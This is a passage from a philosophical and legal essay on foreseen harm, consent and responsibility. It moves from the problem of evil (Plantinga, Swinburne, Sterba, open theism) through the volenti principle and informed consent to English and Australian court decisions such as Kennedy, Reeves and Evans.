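Plantinga called this a defence, not a theodicy, because it only has to show that God and evil can exist together, not what God's reason actually was. Many philosophers think it answers Mackie, but even some who are friendly to Molinism doubt the second step. Bergmann, for example, says that for all he knows, it may not be possible for everyone to have transworld depravity.

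The defence may also explain why God allowed some wrongdoing without explaining why he allowed all the wrongdoing in history. If everyone God could create would do at least one wrong thing, it doesn't follow that he had to let anyone commit a massacre. Similarly, even if every bullet the man with the Bullet Bill gun could fire would do something wrong at some point, he would still have to explain why he fired the ones he knew would kill Angie, Beth and Caroline.

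Richard Swinburne tries to say what the actual reason is. In *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), he argues that it is a great good for people to have real responsibility for one another, and that they can have it only if they are able to harm as well as help. God may permit an evil for the sake of such a good under four conditions:

- God cannot get the good in any other morally permissible way.
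- God does everything else that is needed to bring the good about.
- God has the right to let this person suffer this evil.
- The expected benefit outweighs the evil.

The third condition matters most here, because it concerns what God owes to the victim. Swinburne compares God to a parent. Parents have given their children so much that they may sometimes ask a child to bear a burden for other people's sake, for instance by sending the child to the local school partly to help the neighbourhood. A stranger would have no right to do this. Swinburne concludes that God has a right to ask far more of people than parents do, because God has given them far more.

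Even if God, like a parent, has a right to allow some harm, that right must have limits. Parents may let one child be rude to another so that both learn to settle their quarrels, but they may not let one kill the other so that the killer has a serious choice to make. Swinburne can answer that God gives much more than any parent and can make up for a ruined life after death. But his comparison with parents then supports him only when the harm is small, and when the harm is terrible it supports Bayle, since the mother in Bayle's example has also given her daughters everything they have.

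### Sterba on blocking the worst consequences

Even if freedom justifies God in letting people choose, it may not justify him in letting their choices succeed. James Sterba argues this in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019). Suppose a man aims a gun at a child and pulls the trigger, and God makes the gun jam. The man has freely chosen to commit murder, and he is as wicked as he would have been if the gun had fired. God has respected his choice and saved the child. Ana's bank could do something similar by letting her sign the form and then holding the transfer.

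Sterba's argument relies on the moral requirement that we prevent the significant, and especially the horrendous, consequences of other people's wrongdoing when we can do so easily and without violating anyone's rights. He thinks nearly everyone accepts this requirement. It is narrower than premise 3 because it doesn't require anyone to prevent small harms or bad intentions. Sterba also thinks that concern for freedom favours intervention, because a murder victim loses much more important freedoms than a would-be murderer who is stopped. Just governments restrict people's freedom to attack others for this reason. He concludes that a good and all-powerful God would have prevented every horrendous consequence of wrongdoing, and that since many have occurred, no such God exists.

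Swinburne had already given a reason to resist this conclusion. He thinks that if God always blocked the worst results, people would live in a toy world where their choices did not matter very much. William Hasker similarly argues in *The Triumph of God over Evil* (2008) that people who could count on God to stop serious harm would have little reason to prevent it themselves, and that morality would suffer. Sterba answers that God could wait to see whether anyone else acts and, if nobody does, prevent the worst of the harm but leave some of it, so that people would still regret their failure.

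That answer seems to meet the objection. People in safe, well-policed countries rarely see a murder, yet they still have serious responsibilities to their families, patients and employees. A person doesn't seem to need the power to carry out a genocide to lead a morally serious life.

Peter van Inwagen argues that there may be no natural line between the evils God prevents and those he allows. However many evils God prevented, he could always have prevented one more without losing any of the goods he wanted. He had to stop somewhere, and any stopping point would be arbitrary. This explains why God is not to blame for failing to prevent just one more evil, but it is less convincing as a defence of where the line actually is. A judge may have no reason to choose a sentence of 20 years over one a day shorter, but that would not excuse a sentence of 20 years for stealing a loaf of bread.

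Sceptical theists doubt that human beings can judge such matters. God may have reasons that we cannot understand, so our failure to think of a good reason is poor evidence that there isn't one. Leibniz similarly said, in section 133, that he was trying to show that God cannot lack reasons, not to find out what they are. Sterba replies that hidden reasons usually excuse people because their power is limited. A general may have to let a town burn to win a war, and the townspeople may never learn why. But an all-powerful God does not face such choices, and needs a reason that would hold even for someone who could do anything possible.

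Some philosophers deny that God has any duty to prevent harm. Brian Davies holds that God is, in Aquinas's terms, able but not bound to prevent it, because God is not one moral agent among others with duties and virtues like ours. Mark Murphy, in *God's Own Ethics* (2017), holds that God has good reasons to promote his creatures' welfare but is not required to act on them. If either is right, neither premise 3 nor Sterba's requirement applies to God.

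This position is consistent, and its defenders don't have to find a good that was worth each atrocity. But it means God's goodness no longer gives people much reason to expect his protection. Believers who call God a father usually mean more than that, and if they take comfort in the comparison to a parent, they can't reject it when Bayle compares God to a mother.

Many theists would add that God can compensate victims after death, and that eternal happiness would outweigh anything they suffered. Compensation might settle what God owes them, but it does not show that he was right to let them suffer. A bystander who can easily stop a thief from taking Ana's savings should do so, even if the bystander will repay her with interest the next day.

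Sterba has shown that respect for a wrongdoer's freedom is not a good enough reason to let the worst consequences happen. But he makes the stronger claim that God's existence is logically impossible. To establish that, he would have to rule out every other good that might justify God in allowing those consequences, including goods nobody has thought of. His replies to the sceptical theists make such goods seem unlikely, but it is hard to show they are impossible.

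### What open theism gains

Open theists such as Hasker and Zimmerman deny premise 1 in its traditional form, because they think God knows only how likely people's future free choices are. On this view, when God created each murderer, he did not know that the person would murder. He took a risk, much as parents do when they have a child who might grow up to hurt someone.

This is an advantage for open theism. Welty's argument no longer applies, because the man with the Bullet Bill gun was certain that his bullets would kill. A God who lacks that certainty is more like someone who brings a free person into the world and hopes for the best. An open theist also does not have to explain why God selected a history that contains a particular atrocity, because on this view God did not select it.

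But God does not need certainty to foresee a harm. The adviser's 95% was enough for premise 1, and an open theist's God knows all of a person's thoughts and habits, so he must often be at least that confident. Bergmann makes the related point that such a God would have far more of the kind of influence that parents have over their children, or con artists over the people they trick. He thinks a loving God would use this influence for people's good. If so, open theists also have to explain why it so often fails to prevent terrible crimes.

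Open theists' denial of foreknowledge helps them least after a free choice has been made. Suppose God could not know in advance that a man would shoot at a child. Once the man has pulled the trigger, no further free choice has to occur before the bullet reaches the child. God can see what is happening and still has time to act. Sterba's objection is about this moment, so it applies to an open theist's God as much as to Molina's.

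An open theist can say that God is then only allowing a harm, which is easier to justify than doing one. This would be a good reply for a bystander, but it is weaker for God, who gave the man his life and his powers and keeps them in existence while the man fires. Like the adviser who introduced Ana to the salesman in good faith, God has helped to set up the harm, so he has a stronger reason to stop the bullet than a bystander would have.

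## Consent as a defence: the volenti principle

Most victims of the wrongs that Bayle and Sterba discussed had not consented to them, so nobody can defend God by appealing to their consent. Ana did consent in the consent case, so the adviser can turn to the second reply, *volenti non fit injuria*. If her consent was valid, this principle implies that the adviser did not wrong her by investing her money.

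Under the volenti principle, a person who consented may still have suffered a harm. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, gives the example of someone who agrees to an arm-wrestling match and hurts an arm. That person is injured, but the opponent has done nothing wrong.

### Three effects of consent

People who offer consent as a defence may be claiming any of three things:

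1. Ana's consent released the adviser from a duty to her.
2. Ana has to bear the cost if things go badly.
3. Ana is responsible for the loss, and the adviser is not.

Consent can prevent an act from wronging someone without making that person bear the whole loss. Suppose Ana's adviser promises to refund half of any loss, and she agrees to an investment on those terms. The adviser may then invest her money without wronging her, but must refund half the loss if the investment fails.

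The burden of a loss can also shift to someone who never decided to accept it. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon (2013) describes a gym that is closing and tells its members that it will give away anything still in the lockers after 1 April. One member means to collect his shoes and tennis racquet but forgets. Scanlon thinks the gym may dispose of them, even though the member never chose to give them up, because it warned him and he had the chance to fetch them.

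The first claim can also be true without the third. Suppose Ana hears both percentages, thinks about them and tells the adviser to go ahead. The adviser now has permission to move her money, but still controls the transfer and knows what it will probably lead to. If the investment made her rich, the adviser would deserve some of the credit, so her consent can't have made her solely responsible for the result. The adviser would still be responsible for a loss, but for one whose risk she accepted rather than one imposed on her. This usually removes the blame, but if Ana supports a disabled brother, her consent can't release the adviser from any duty owed to him.

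Scanlon's lecture handout *Health Care and Responsibility* (2019) separates two questions. The first is whether an outcome reflects what a person is like, which matters for blame. The second is whether we have done enough for the person by giving them the opportunity to avoid the outcome, which matters for what we still owe them. This second question concerns what Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, calls substantive responsibility, which is how people's claims on one another should depend on their opportunities and choices. An adviser could have done enough for Ana by giving her the opportunity to avoid the loss and still share responsibility for it in the sense that matters for blame.

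Someone can also be responsible for a choice that does not release anyone else from responsibility. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that a false belief by itself can undermine a person's consent without making her decision less her own. If Taylor is right and Ana misjudged the risk, she may have directed her own choice and be answerable for it without having given the adviser permission to invest.

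### Feinberg's principle and its limits

Joel Feinberg used volenti to limit the criminal law. *Harm to Self*, the third of his four volumes on the subject, covers consent, coercion and the risks people take with their own lives. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he held that the state has a good reason to make something a crime only if it wrongfully harms or offends other people. He also held that, under volenti, a harm is not wrongful if the victim consented to it, and harm that people do to themselves counts as wrongful only if their choice was substantially non-voluntary. On this view, whether the state may step in to protect Ana depends on how voluntary her choice was, not on how foolish it was.

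Irving Kristol challenged this kind of liberalism with the case of adults who freely agree to fight as gladiators. If volenti has no exceptions, neither fighter wrongs the other, and anyone who wants to ban the fight seems to need legal moralism, the view that the state may forbid conduct just because it is immoral. Gerald Dworkin's *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) explores a way to avoid legal moralism by limiting volenti. If a person can consent to a harm and still be wronged by it, the state could ban the fight for the fighters' sake.

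*Consent to Harm* (2009) considers one possible limit on consent, which is that nobody can consent to a violation of their dignity. Geisinger (2021) raises a related worry about the law of battery, arguing that the idea that consent "magically" makes a contact acceptable puts autonomy above dignity and bodily integrity. These limits give Ana little help, since a bad investment is hardly an affront to her dignity. If the adviser wronged her despite her valid consent, it must be for another reason.

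### Duties that consent leaves in place

Schaber (2020), in *The Volenti Maxim*, argues for a more general reason, that valid consent releases people only from duties that depend on consent, which he calls "consent-sensitive". Other duties hold whatever a person agrees to, and anyone who breaches one wrongs the person who consented.

The duty to leave Ana's money alone is clearly consent-sensitive. A duty that isn't is harder to identify, but one candidate comes from Kant's prohibition on using people merely as a means. In *Never Merely as a Means*, Fahmy argues that this prohibition covers both duties that are consent-sensitive and duties that aren't. A salesman who sees Ana only as a way to reach his monthly target might therefore wrong her even if she knows all about him and buys anyway.

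A more ordinary example works even if consent can remove any duty. In Healey's *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (2018), a patient agrees that a surgeon may perform either of two procedures. The surgeon believes the first is much better for the patient but performs the second. The patient's consent covered the operation, but it did not release the surgeon from a separate duty to choose the procedure that seemed best, so the surgeon has wronged the patient.

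The adviser also has more than one duty to Ana, including a duty to leave her money alone unless she agrees and a duty to look after her financial interests. A plain "yes" releases the adviser from the first, but to release the adviser from the second, she would have to say something like "I know you think this is a bad idea, but I want to do it." Anyone who thinks she could still have a complaint after that has to say which duty remains. If too many duties remain even after consent like this, adults will be unable to permit much.

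### What the adviser should consider after a yes

Healey also explains how consent changes a person's reasons. Without Ana's consent, the adviser may not invest her savings on the grounds that the returns might be good for her, and need not work out how much she would mind, because her right over the savings replaces that calculation. Once she consents, the adviser has to weigh the possible gain against the 80% chance that she will lose everything. Her consent is not itself a reason to invest, just as permission to touch someone's knee is not a reason to touch it.

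The legal philosopher Michelle Dempsey argues instead that consent permits people to disregard reasons based on the consenter's well-being. An adviser with Ana's consent could then ignore the likely loss altogether. Healey objects that Dempsey's account calls for consent in the wrong cases. People may buy the last cinema tickets without the consent of someone who badly needed to see the film. But they need a neighbour's consent to borrow his car while he is on holiday, even if they return it undamaged with a full tank and he never finds out.

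These examples are good evidence that consent controls rights and not well-being. If so, the adviser's forecast still matters after Ana says yes. An adviser who sees no good reason to risk Ana's savings may act wrongly by investing them, even if she has no complaint. Healey similarly argues that someone who destroys a great painting with its owner's permission does not wrong the owner, but may still act wrongly.

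### Whether a predicted yes can be valid

A forecast that Ana would agree can't replace her agreement. Simons thinks of consent as something like a decision to permit another person's conduct. He notes that if it were enough that someone would have said yes, people who are asleep or unconscious would often count as consenting. He accepts that such hypothetical consent sometimes justifies acting when nobody can ask. But the adviser can easily ask Ana, so must ask her even if the answer is certain.

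Consent must also be valid. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require that the person be able to make her own decisions, agree voluntarily and understand what she is agreeing to.

Ana, like Omar, can be both free and predictable, and Scanlon's account helps to explain why. One reason people want to make their own choices is that the results are then more likely to suit them. For that, their choices must depend on what they like and value, but can still have outside causes. Stimulating someone's brain would break the connection between their values and their choices, whereas a forecast based on Ana's tastes relies on it.

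But the adviser may be confident for a reason that does undermine Ana's freedom. Suppose a violent lender has told her to find a large sum by Friday, and the investment is her only hope. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, argues that a third party's threat can invalidate consent even if the person receiving it can do nothing about the threat. Here the threat, rather than the forecast, would undermine Ana's consent. But an adviser who based the forecast on the threat could not claim to have taken her yes at face value.

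How much capacity a person needs to consent also depends on what is at stake. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, observes that we would let a little girl buy a chocolate mouse but might not accept her consent to surgery without her parents' agreement. After a bottle of wine, Ana may have the capacity to order dinner but not to risk her life savings.

The basis for the 95% therefore matters. If the adviser thinks that Ana would agree at these odds but refuse at worse ones, she is responding to the terms of the offer. If the adviser is 95% sure that she would agree to anything on a Friday night, her yes is poor evidence of what she wants. An adviser who chose Friday night for that reason would be relying on the effects of the wine, despite not having poured it. This is a little like one of Dougherty's examples, in which a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes people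 less concerned about risk. The patient then agrees to an operation because of the drug, and the consent is invalid.

As for understanding, Ana clearly needs to know about the 80% chance of a loss. It is less clear that she needs to know about the adviser's 95% forecast that she would agree, since this is not information about the investment, though she might still like to know it. Dougherty thinks that professionals have some duties of disclosure for the sake of transparency, so that others can hold them to account, and that breaching these duties does not invalidate consent. A duty to disclose the 95% forecast would probably be of this kind, unless the adviser had used it to decide how to word the request.

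### Relying on a known mistake

The adviser's knowledge of the investment affects Ana's consent more directly. Dougherty compares two researchers who each give a patient a radium enema. The first, in 1900, doesn't know that radioactivity is dangerous and discloses all the risks known at the time. The second, in 2000, knows about the danger and doesn't disclose it. Only the second patient can complain that nondisclosure made their consent invalid. So a party that foresees more must disclose more before it can rely on people's consent.

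Suppose that Ana has not heard the odds and thinks that the investment is fairly safe. The case against relying on her consent is then:

1. Ana agrees because she believes that the chance of a loss is only 10%.
2. The adviser knows that it is 80%, and that she would refuse if she knew this.
3. A person who is so wrong about the main risk of a decision is too badly placed to make it.
4. If someone knows that a person agreed only because she was too badly placed to decide, they can't appeal to her agreement to justify interfering with her body or property.
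5. So the adviser can't appeal to Ana's consent to justify investing her money.

The fourth step is close to a principle of Dougherty's, which applies even if the adviser did not cause the mistake and cannot correct it. In Dougherty's example, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter, and they share no language. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would avoid that risk, but the shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing first. The medic gestures, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty thinks this isn't valid consent, because the refugee knows nothing of the risk or the alternatives, so the medic must act in the refugee's best interests. The adviser has less of an excuse than the medic, because Ana would understand a warning.

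An adviser who was innocently unaware of the mistake would be in a better position. Taylor discusses two cases, also from Dougherty, in which Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney refuses to store anything a dictator has owned. In one case, Candace knows this and hides the skis' history. In the other, neither woman knows the history. Courtney's state of mind is the same in both, so her consent may be equally defective in both, and Candace's ignorance may only excuse her in the second. Whether or not that is right, a Candace who knows has no defence. This supports Renzo's (2022) complaint that philosophers have concentrated on the person giving consent and paid too little attention to the person receiving it.

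The adviser can also use foresight as a defence. Dougherty holds that withholding information invalidates consent only if the person consented because the information was withheld. If it would have made no difference, the person can still make a separate complaint that the other party carelessly risked that it would. An adviser who knew that Ana would sign at 80% took no such risk. That may weaken her complaint, but the defence relies on a claim about what she would have done, which is hard to check after she has lost her money, and it would have been easier to tell her beforehand.

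Ana might instead choose not to find out. Many people accept terms and conditions without reading them, and Dougherty thinks they can't blame their ignorance on someone who took reasonable steps to inform them. Whether the steps were reasonable depends partly on what the person who took them knows about the reader. An adviser who prints the 80% figure on page 14, expecting Ana to stop reading at page 3, has not taken reasonable steps.

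The case is harder if Ana hears the 80% figure and doesn't believe it. In one of Dougherty's examples, a patient is told that a tube will take cells from their stomach, wrongly insists that it will take photographs, and agrees to either procedure. The consent is valid despite the false belief. If Ana says "I think you're wrong about the odds, but I'd do it even if you were right", her mistake doesn't matter either. If she would refuse at 80%, the adviser knows that she is acting on a mistake, and Dougherty's principle may imply that her consent is invalid. That seems too strict, because she knows what the adviser thinks and has decided to trust her own judgement. If this were not enough for valid consent, people could hardly ever consent to something against an expert's advice.

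### The right to choose badly

Anti-paternalists will say that the argument from known mistakes gives the adviser too much power over Ana. *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism* explains that Feinberg rejected the idea that protecting people from themselves is always a good reason for a criminal ban. Adults may risk their own money unwisely, and if only wise consent counted, nobody could help them do so. Scanlon adds that losing a choice other people make for themselves can be humiliating, as when a mother insists on choosing her teenager's clothes.

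This is a strong objection to overruling Ana, but the adviser can correct the mistake without overruling her, by telling her that the chance of a loss is 80%. If she still invests, the argument no longer applies, however unwise her choice is.

Hyams gives another reason to think the argument isn't paternalist. If the aim were to protect people from poor decisions, the source of their false beliefs would not matter, because a decision based on a false belief is just as likely to be poor whoever is to blame for the belief. But we tend to think that consent fails when someone deliberately withheld information, and not when the ignorance was the consenter's own fault. Hyams explains some limits on consent by the principle that people should not gain from violating others' rights, where a permission counts as a gain. Bromwich and Millum (2013), writing about medical research, similarly argue that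 the main purpose of disclosure is to prevent illegitimate control over someone's decision, which they regard as a form of fraud.

These explanations work best when the party has a duty to share what it knows. A stranger who sells Ana shares because he expects the price to fall may not have to tell her so. Dougherty's principle doesn't mention such a duty, so it might seem to condemn every trader who knows more than the other side. Dougherty can reply that how well placed a person must be to make a choice depends on the kind of choice, since people need to be more sober to get a tattoo than to ride a roller coaster. Perhaps traders need less protection because they expect to look after themselves. This is plausible for strangers, but Ana pays her adviser so that she doesn't have to rely on her own knowledge.

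Foreseen regret is a weaker reason to set Ana's consent aside. If she knows the odds and loses, she will probably regret it, but people also regret losing sensible bets. Suppose the adviser expects her to regret even a win, because in a year she will want a quiet life and think the gamble was reckless. She may not have considered this, so the adviser should mention it. But if she still wants to go ahead, it is hard to see why her opinion next year should count for more than her opinion now in deciding what to do with her savings.

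### Choices that Ana carries out herself

Volenti fits the consent case directly, because the adviser makes the investment that Ana permitted. In the other three cases, Ana makes the investment herself, whatever else she has allowed the adviser to do.

To defend her own acts, the adviser needs the wider idea that people can't complain about dangers they knowingly choose to face. Lawyers call this "assumption of risk". *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002) treats that label as covering several different things, including a contractual waiver and the victim's own carelessness. Dorfman (2014), in *Assumption of Risk, After All*, defends the idea as part of common-sense morality. In one of his examples, sophisticated investors can't complain when their shares collapse because of bad luck. He thinks a person becomes the owner of a known risk by choosing to face it, without needing an agreement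 with anyone else.

Critics object that agreeing to face a danger is different from agreeing to excuse whoever created it. A patient who has an operation knowing that any surgeon might be careless has not agreed to forgive carelessness. Dorfman thinks such objections are misplaced or overblown, but this one has some force against the adviser who watched. Ana may have taken ownership of the risk that the investment would fail without giving up her complaint about the adviser's silence.

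Simons (2013), in *Exploring the Relationship between Consent, Assumption of Risk, and Victim Negligence*, argues that the two defences are equally good in principle but typically arise on different facts. When someone consents, both people usually benefit, or the other person justifiably relies on the agreement. These features are often missing when someone merely takes a risk. Both are missing in the watching case, where the adviser gains nothing from the sale and does not rely on anything Ana has said.

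The adviser therefore needs some other reason why Ana should bear the loss. Dougherty borrows a case from Scanlon in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it somewhere safer, and a pedestrian takes a short cut through the site and gets hurt. Whether the pedestrian can complain depends not only on the pedestrian's choice but also on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable precautions and publicised the danger. An adviser who warned Ana clearly could say that she had a fair chance to avoid the loss, but watching in silence would not have helped to give her that chance.

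Ana could also consent to the silence itself. Suppose that in January she told the adviser, "Don't warn me off things. I want to make my own mistakes." Volenti would apply directly, because she would have released the adviser from the duty to warn her. But how much she had agreed to would still be unclear. Dougherty imagines someone who agrees to let a friend surprise them and then gets punched. The person who was punched can reasonably complain that this was not what they had in mind. If Ana was thinking of a few bad months on the stock market, she could say the same about losing everything.

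## What courts decide when a harmful choice was foreseen

Judges have ruled on both of the adviser's replies, mostly in cases where someone died. A defendant who relies on volenti claims that the injured person accepted the risk and so has no complaint. A defendant can also argue that a later voluntary act caused the harm instead, a defence called *novus actus interveniens* ("a new act coming in between").

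### Knowing about a risk and accepting it

In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a labourer was drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew a stone might fall, and one did. His employer argued that he had consented by staying at work. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument because knowing about a danger is not the same as agreeing to bear it. Casemine's summary of a later case, *Reeves v. Commissioner Of Police For Metropolis*, cites the decision for the definition of volenti as assent to a risk.

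The defence therefore requires that the injured person fully understood the risk and freely accepted it, including the prospect of having no claim if harmed. The defendant must prove both, according to the list of earlier decisions in another case summary, *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis v Reeves*.

The defence succeeded in *Imperial Chemical Industries v Shatwell* (1964), one of the decisions on that list. Two men who fired explosives in a quarry tested the wiring in the open, although they had been told to do it from a shelter, and an explosion injured them both. One sued the employer for the other's carelessness and lost, because both men knew the danger and had chosen together to ignore it.

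In the consent case, the adviser would have to prove that Ana knew the odds and agreed to bear the loss. This defence, called volenti, is less useful to the adviser who watches, because Ana never agreed to the adviser's silence. In *Dann v Hamilton* (1939), a passenger had accepted a lift from a driver she knew had been drinking. The judge doubted that volenti could ever excuse careless conduct that came after the consent.

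### The heroin supplier

Simon Kennedy lived in a hostel with Marco Bosque. One night in September 1996, Bosque told Kennedy that he wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, then prepared a dose of heroin and gave it to him in a syringe. Bosque injected himself and died.

A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter in 1997, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, referred the case in 2004, according to its *Kennedy, Simon*. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2005, but the House of Lords overturned it in October 2007.

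The prosecutors did not allege gross negligence, so they needed an unlawful act by Kennedy that caused the death. *Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary that quotes the judgment at length, explains why each candidate failed:

- Supplying heroin was a crime, but it did not cause the death, because Bosque then made his own decision to take the drug.
- Causing someone to take a noxious substance was also a crime, but Kennedy had not caused an informed adult to do what that adult decided to do.
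- Kennedy could not be an accomplice, because injecting oneself with heroin was not a crime in Britain and Bosque had therefore committed none.
- Administering a noxious substance was a crime, but Bosque had administered it to himself.

The third point has an odd consequence. The commentary suggests that in a country where using heroin is illegal, a supplier who did exactly what Kennedy did could be guilty of manslaughter because they had assisted the user's offence. Kennedy's moral responsibility for the death hardly seems to depend on whether Bosque was breaking a drugs law.

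The Court of Appeal had asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely injects the drug and dies. The Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never" (quoted by the Court of Appeal in *R v Burgess*, 2008). They relied on Hart and Honoré's principle and on Glanville Williams, who had written that urging someone to act may make the act much more likely without causing it the way a stove causes a kettle to boil.

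"Never" means that the supplier's degree of foresight makes no difference. Kennedy had prepared the syringe for Bosque to inject himself, so he must have been almost certain that Bosque would do it, and his warning shows that he had at least considered that Bosque might die. A supplier who was 95% sure of both the injection and the death would have the same defence.

But the judges listed exceptions to the rule for choices made by the young or the vulnerable, under duress or necessity, or because of deception or mistake. So an adviser who knew that Ana was mistaken about the odds could not safely rely on Kennedy's case.

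The rule also depends on who performs the last act. In an earlier case, *Rogers*, a man had physically helped a friend to inject himself, and the Lords said his manslaughter conviction was wrong. But they accepted that two people might sometimes administer a drug together, in which case the survivor could be guilty. The Court of Appeal soon applied this distinction to Jeffrey Byram, who had prepared a dose and held the syringe in place while, on his account, his friend pressed the plunger. The judges thought a jury could have convicted him on the basis of joint administration, but they quashed his conviction because he had pleaded guilty on a mistaken view of the law.

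A supplier can also become responsible after the choice. In *R v Evans* (2009), a woman gave heroin to her teenage half-sister, who injected it and fell seriously ill. The woman stayed with her but did not call for help because she feared getting into trouble. The girl died, and the Court of Appeal upheld the woman's conviction for manslaughter by gross negligence. Because she had helped to create a danger to the girl's life, she had to take reasonable steps to save her once she knew, or should have known, about the danger. Under Kennedy's principle, she had not caused the injection, but she could still be liable for failing to get help afterwards. She was like the poisoner who can still warn the man before he drinks his tea, except that her half-sister had chosen to take the drug.

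### The prisoner

Eight years before they cleared Kennedy, the Lords refused both defences to the London police in a case described in *Wednesday Law Report* (O'Hanlon, 1999). Martin Lynch was in a police cell, and the officers knew that he might try to kill himself. A doctor examined him and told them to observe him frequently. The officers neglected a simple precaution with the cell, and Lynch took his own life a few minutes after one of them had checked on him. The doctor had found no particular mental disturbance, so the courts treated Lynch as a man of sound mind.

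The action for damages went through three courts:

| Court | Did the police's carelessness cause the death? | Lynch's share | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | No, Lynch's own act was the sole cause | 100% | None |
| Court of Appeal, by a majority | Yes | No deduction | £8,690 |
| House of Lords, by a majority | Yes | 50% | Half of that sum |

The police had admitted that they owed Lynch a duty to take reasonable care to prevent his suicide and that they had breached it. Lord Hoffmann thought this admission ruled out both defences. His reasoning on causation, set out in steps, was roughly:

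1. The police had a duty to take reasonable care to stop Lynch from deliberately killing himself.
2. Breaching that duty can have consequences in law only if the breach can count as a cause of his death.
3. If a deliberate suicide always breaks the causal link, the breach could never count as a cause of it.
4. So anyone who accepts the duty has to reject the claim that Lynch's choice broke the link.

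A similar argument defeats the defence of consent (volenti), because a duty to guard someone against their own act would be worthless if the act cancelled the duty. The Court of Appeal also thought that Lynch had chosen to die but had not consented to the officers' carelessness.

Lord Hobhouse dissented. He thought voluntary suicide should be an exception, and gave the example of a political prisoner who kills himself to make a statement. It does seem strange for the prisoner's family to claim damages because the guards failed to stop a protest he had planned with a clear mind.

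His dissent also exposes a weakness in the third step. A duty that protected only prisoners with impaired judgement would not be empty, because there are many such prisoners. Lord Hoffmann has to answer that the police had admitted a wider duty, which covered Lynch himself. That was a good answer to the police, but it does not show that their duty should have been so wide.

Lord Hoffmann later described the duty more narrowly. In *Tomlinson v Congleton* (2003), about a man who injured himself diving into a shallow lake, he said that people have a duty to protect others from obvious risks only where there is "no genuine and informed choice", and gave the despair of prisoners as an example. This narrower duty makes the decision about Lynch easier to defend, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier assumption that Lynch was of sound mind.

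### Why the prisoner's share was half

Lord Hoffmann thought it was common sense that both the officers' carelessness and Lynch himself had caused the death. A 1945 statute allows judges to reduce damages by whatever amount they think just when the victim was partly at fault, and the Lords halved the damages. Assigning all the responsibility to Lynch, as the trial judge had done, would have amounted to saying that the police owed him no duty.

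The 50% figure was a way to divide damages that had to be divided somehow, not a measure of how much blame either side deserved. The Lords did not arrive at it by estimating how likely Lynch was to attempt suicide, or how much the precaution would have reduced the risk. Nothing in Lord Hoffmann's reasoning implies that the officers' share would have doubled if they had been twice as sure of the danger.

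Bosque and Lynch both acted deliberately, yet the Lords held that only Bosque's act broke the causal link. The simplest explanation is that the judges used "cause" partly to express a view about who should answer for the death. This casts doubt on the idea that judges first discover what caused a death and then assign responsibility for it. It also supports Glanville Williams's admission that his doctrine concerned responsibility, not the scientific study of behaviour.

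The cases also differ because Kennedy faced prison for a serious crime, while the police faced a modest claim for damages. The decision that cleared him therefore does not settle whether Bosque's family could have sued him. But civil judges have reached similar results in many cases where nobody had a duty to protect the person making the choice.

### Foresight without a duty

Allen explains in *The Right to Life in a Suicidal State* that before imposing a duty of care, English judges ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties had a close enough relationship, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Foreseeing a harm answers only the first question, so foreseeing even a death, Allen writes, "triggers no duty to prevent it".

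In *Stuart v Kirkland-Veenstra* (2009), two Australian police officers found Ronald Veenstra in his car at dawn, with clear signs that he had been planning to kill himself. He told them he no longer meant to do it and would go home and speak to his wife. He seemed rational, declined their help and drove away. He took his own life later that day. The High Court of Australia held that the officers had owed him no duty of care. Allen notes that they would not have been liable in negligence even if they had stood by and watched him die.

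Two further decisions on the Reeves list concern people whose behaviour others had good reason to expect. In *Vellino* (2001), a man had a history of escaping the police by jumping from the window of his flat. During one arrest he jumped again and was badly hurt. The Court of Appeal held that the officers had no duty to protect him from injury while he was trying to escape. In *Mitchell v Glasgow City Council* (2009), a council knew that one of its tenants was violent towards a neighbour. It called the tenant to a meeting about his behaviour without warning the neighbour, and the tenant then killed the neighbour. The House of Lords held that the council had no duty to warn him.

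In Germany, someone who fails to make an easy rescue can go to prison for up to a year. But Allen reports that the duty does not apply when someone who is not mentally disordered attempts suicide, because German lawyers regard the danger as an act of that person's will. So a legal system can adopt something like premise 3 and still exempt harms that people knowingly choose for themselves.

Foresight still matters where a special relationship exists. The High Court's *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2005) contrasts Lynch's case with *Orange* (2002), in which a prisoner killed himself but the police had no reason to expect it. They owed him a general duty to look after his health and safety, but not a specific duty to prevent his suicide. According to Lord Hoffmann, the specific duty came from the police's control over prisoners, combined with the special danger that people in prison will take their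 own lives. Because the officers holding Lynch foresaw the risk, they knew what their duty required, but foresight would not have created a duty to a stranger in the street.

The same kind of relationship can require people to pass on what they know. In *Kirkham* (1989), the police knew that a man was suicidal but did not tell the prison that received him. The judgment, as published by BAILII, records the trial judge's finding that the prison would probably have put him on the hospital wing, where his suicide would probably have been prevented. The police's silence was therefore an effective cause of his death.

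Human rights law gives foresight a larger role. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, public authorities must take reasonable precautions when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. In *Rabone* (2012), a hospital owed this duty to a suicidal voluntary patient and breached it by letting her go home for the weekend. Allen argues that the duty should extend to anyone at such risk whom the authorities know about, wherever that person is. If judges accepted this, the duty would depend almost entirely on foresight. But it would fall on states, which already have a general duty to protect life, and the precautions would have to respect a person's right to decide.

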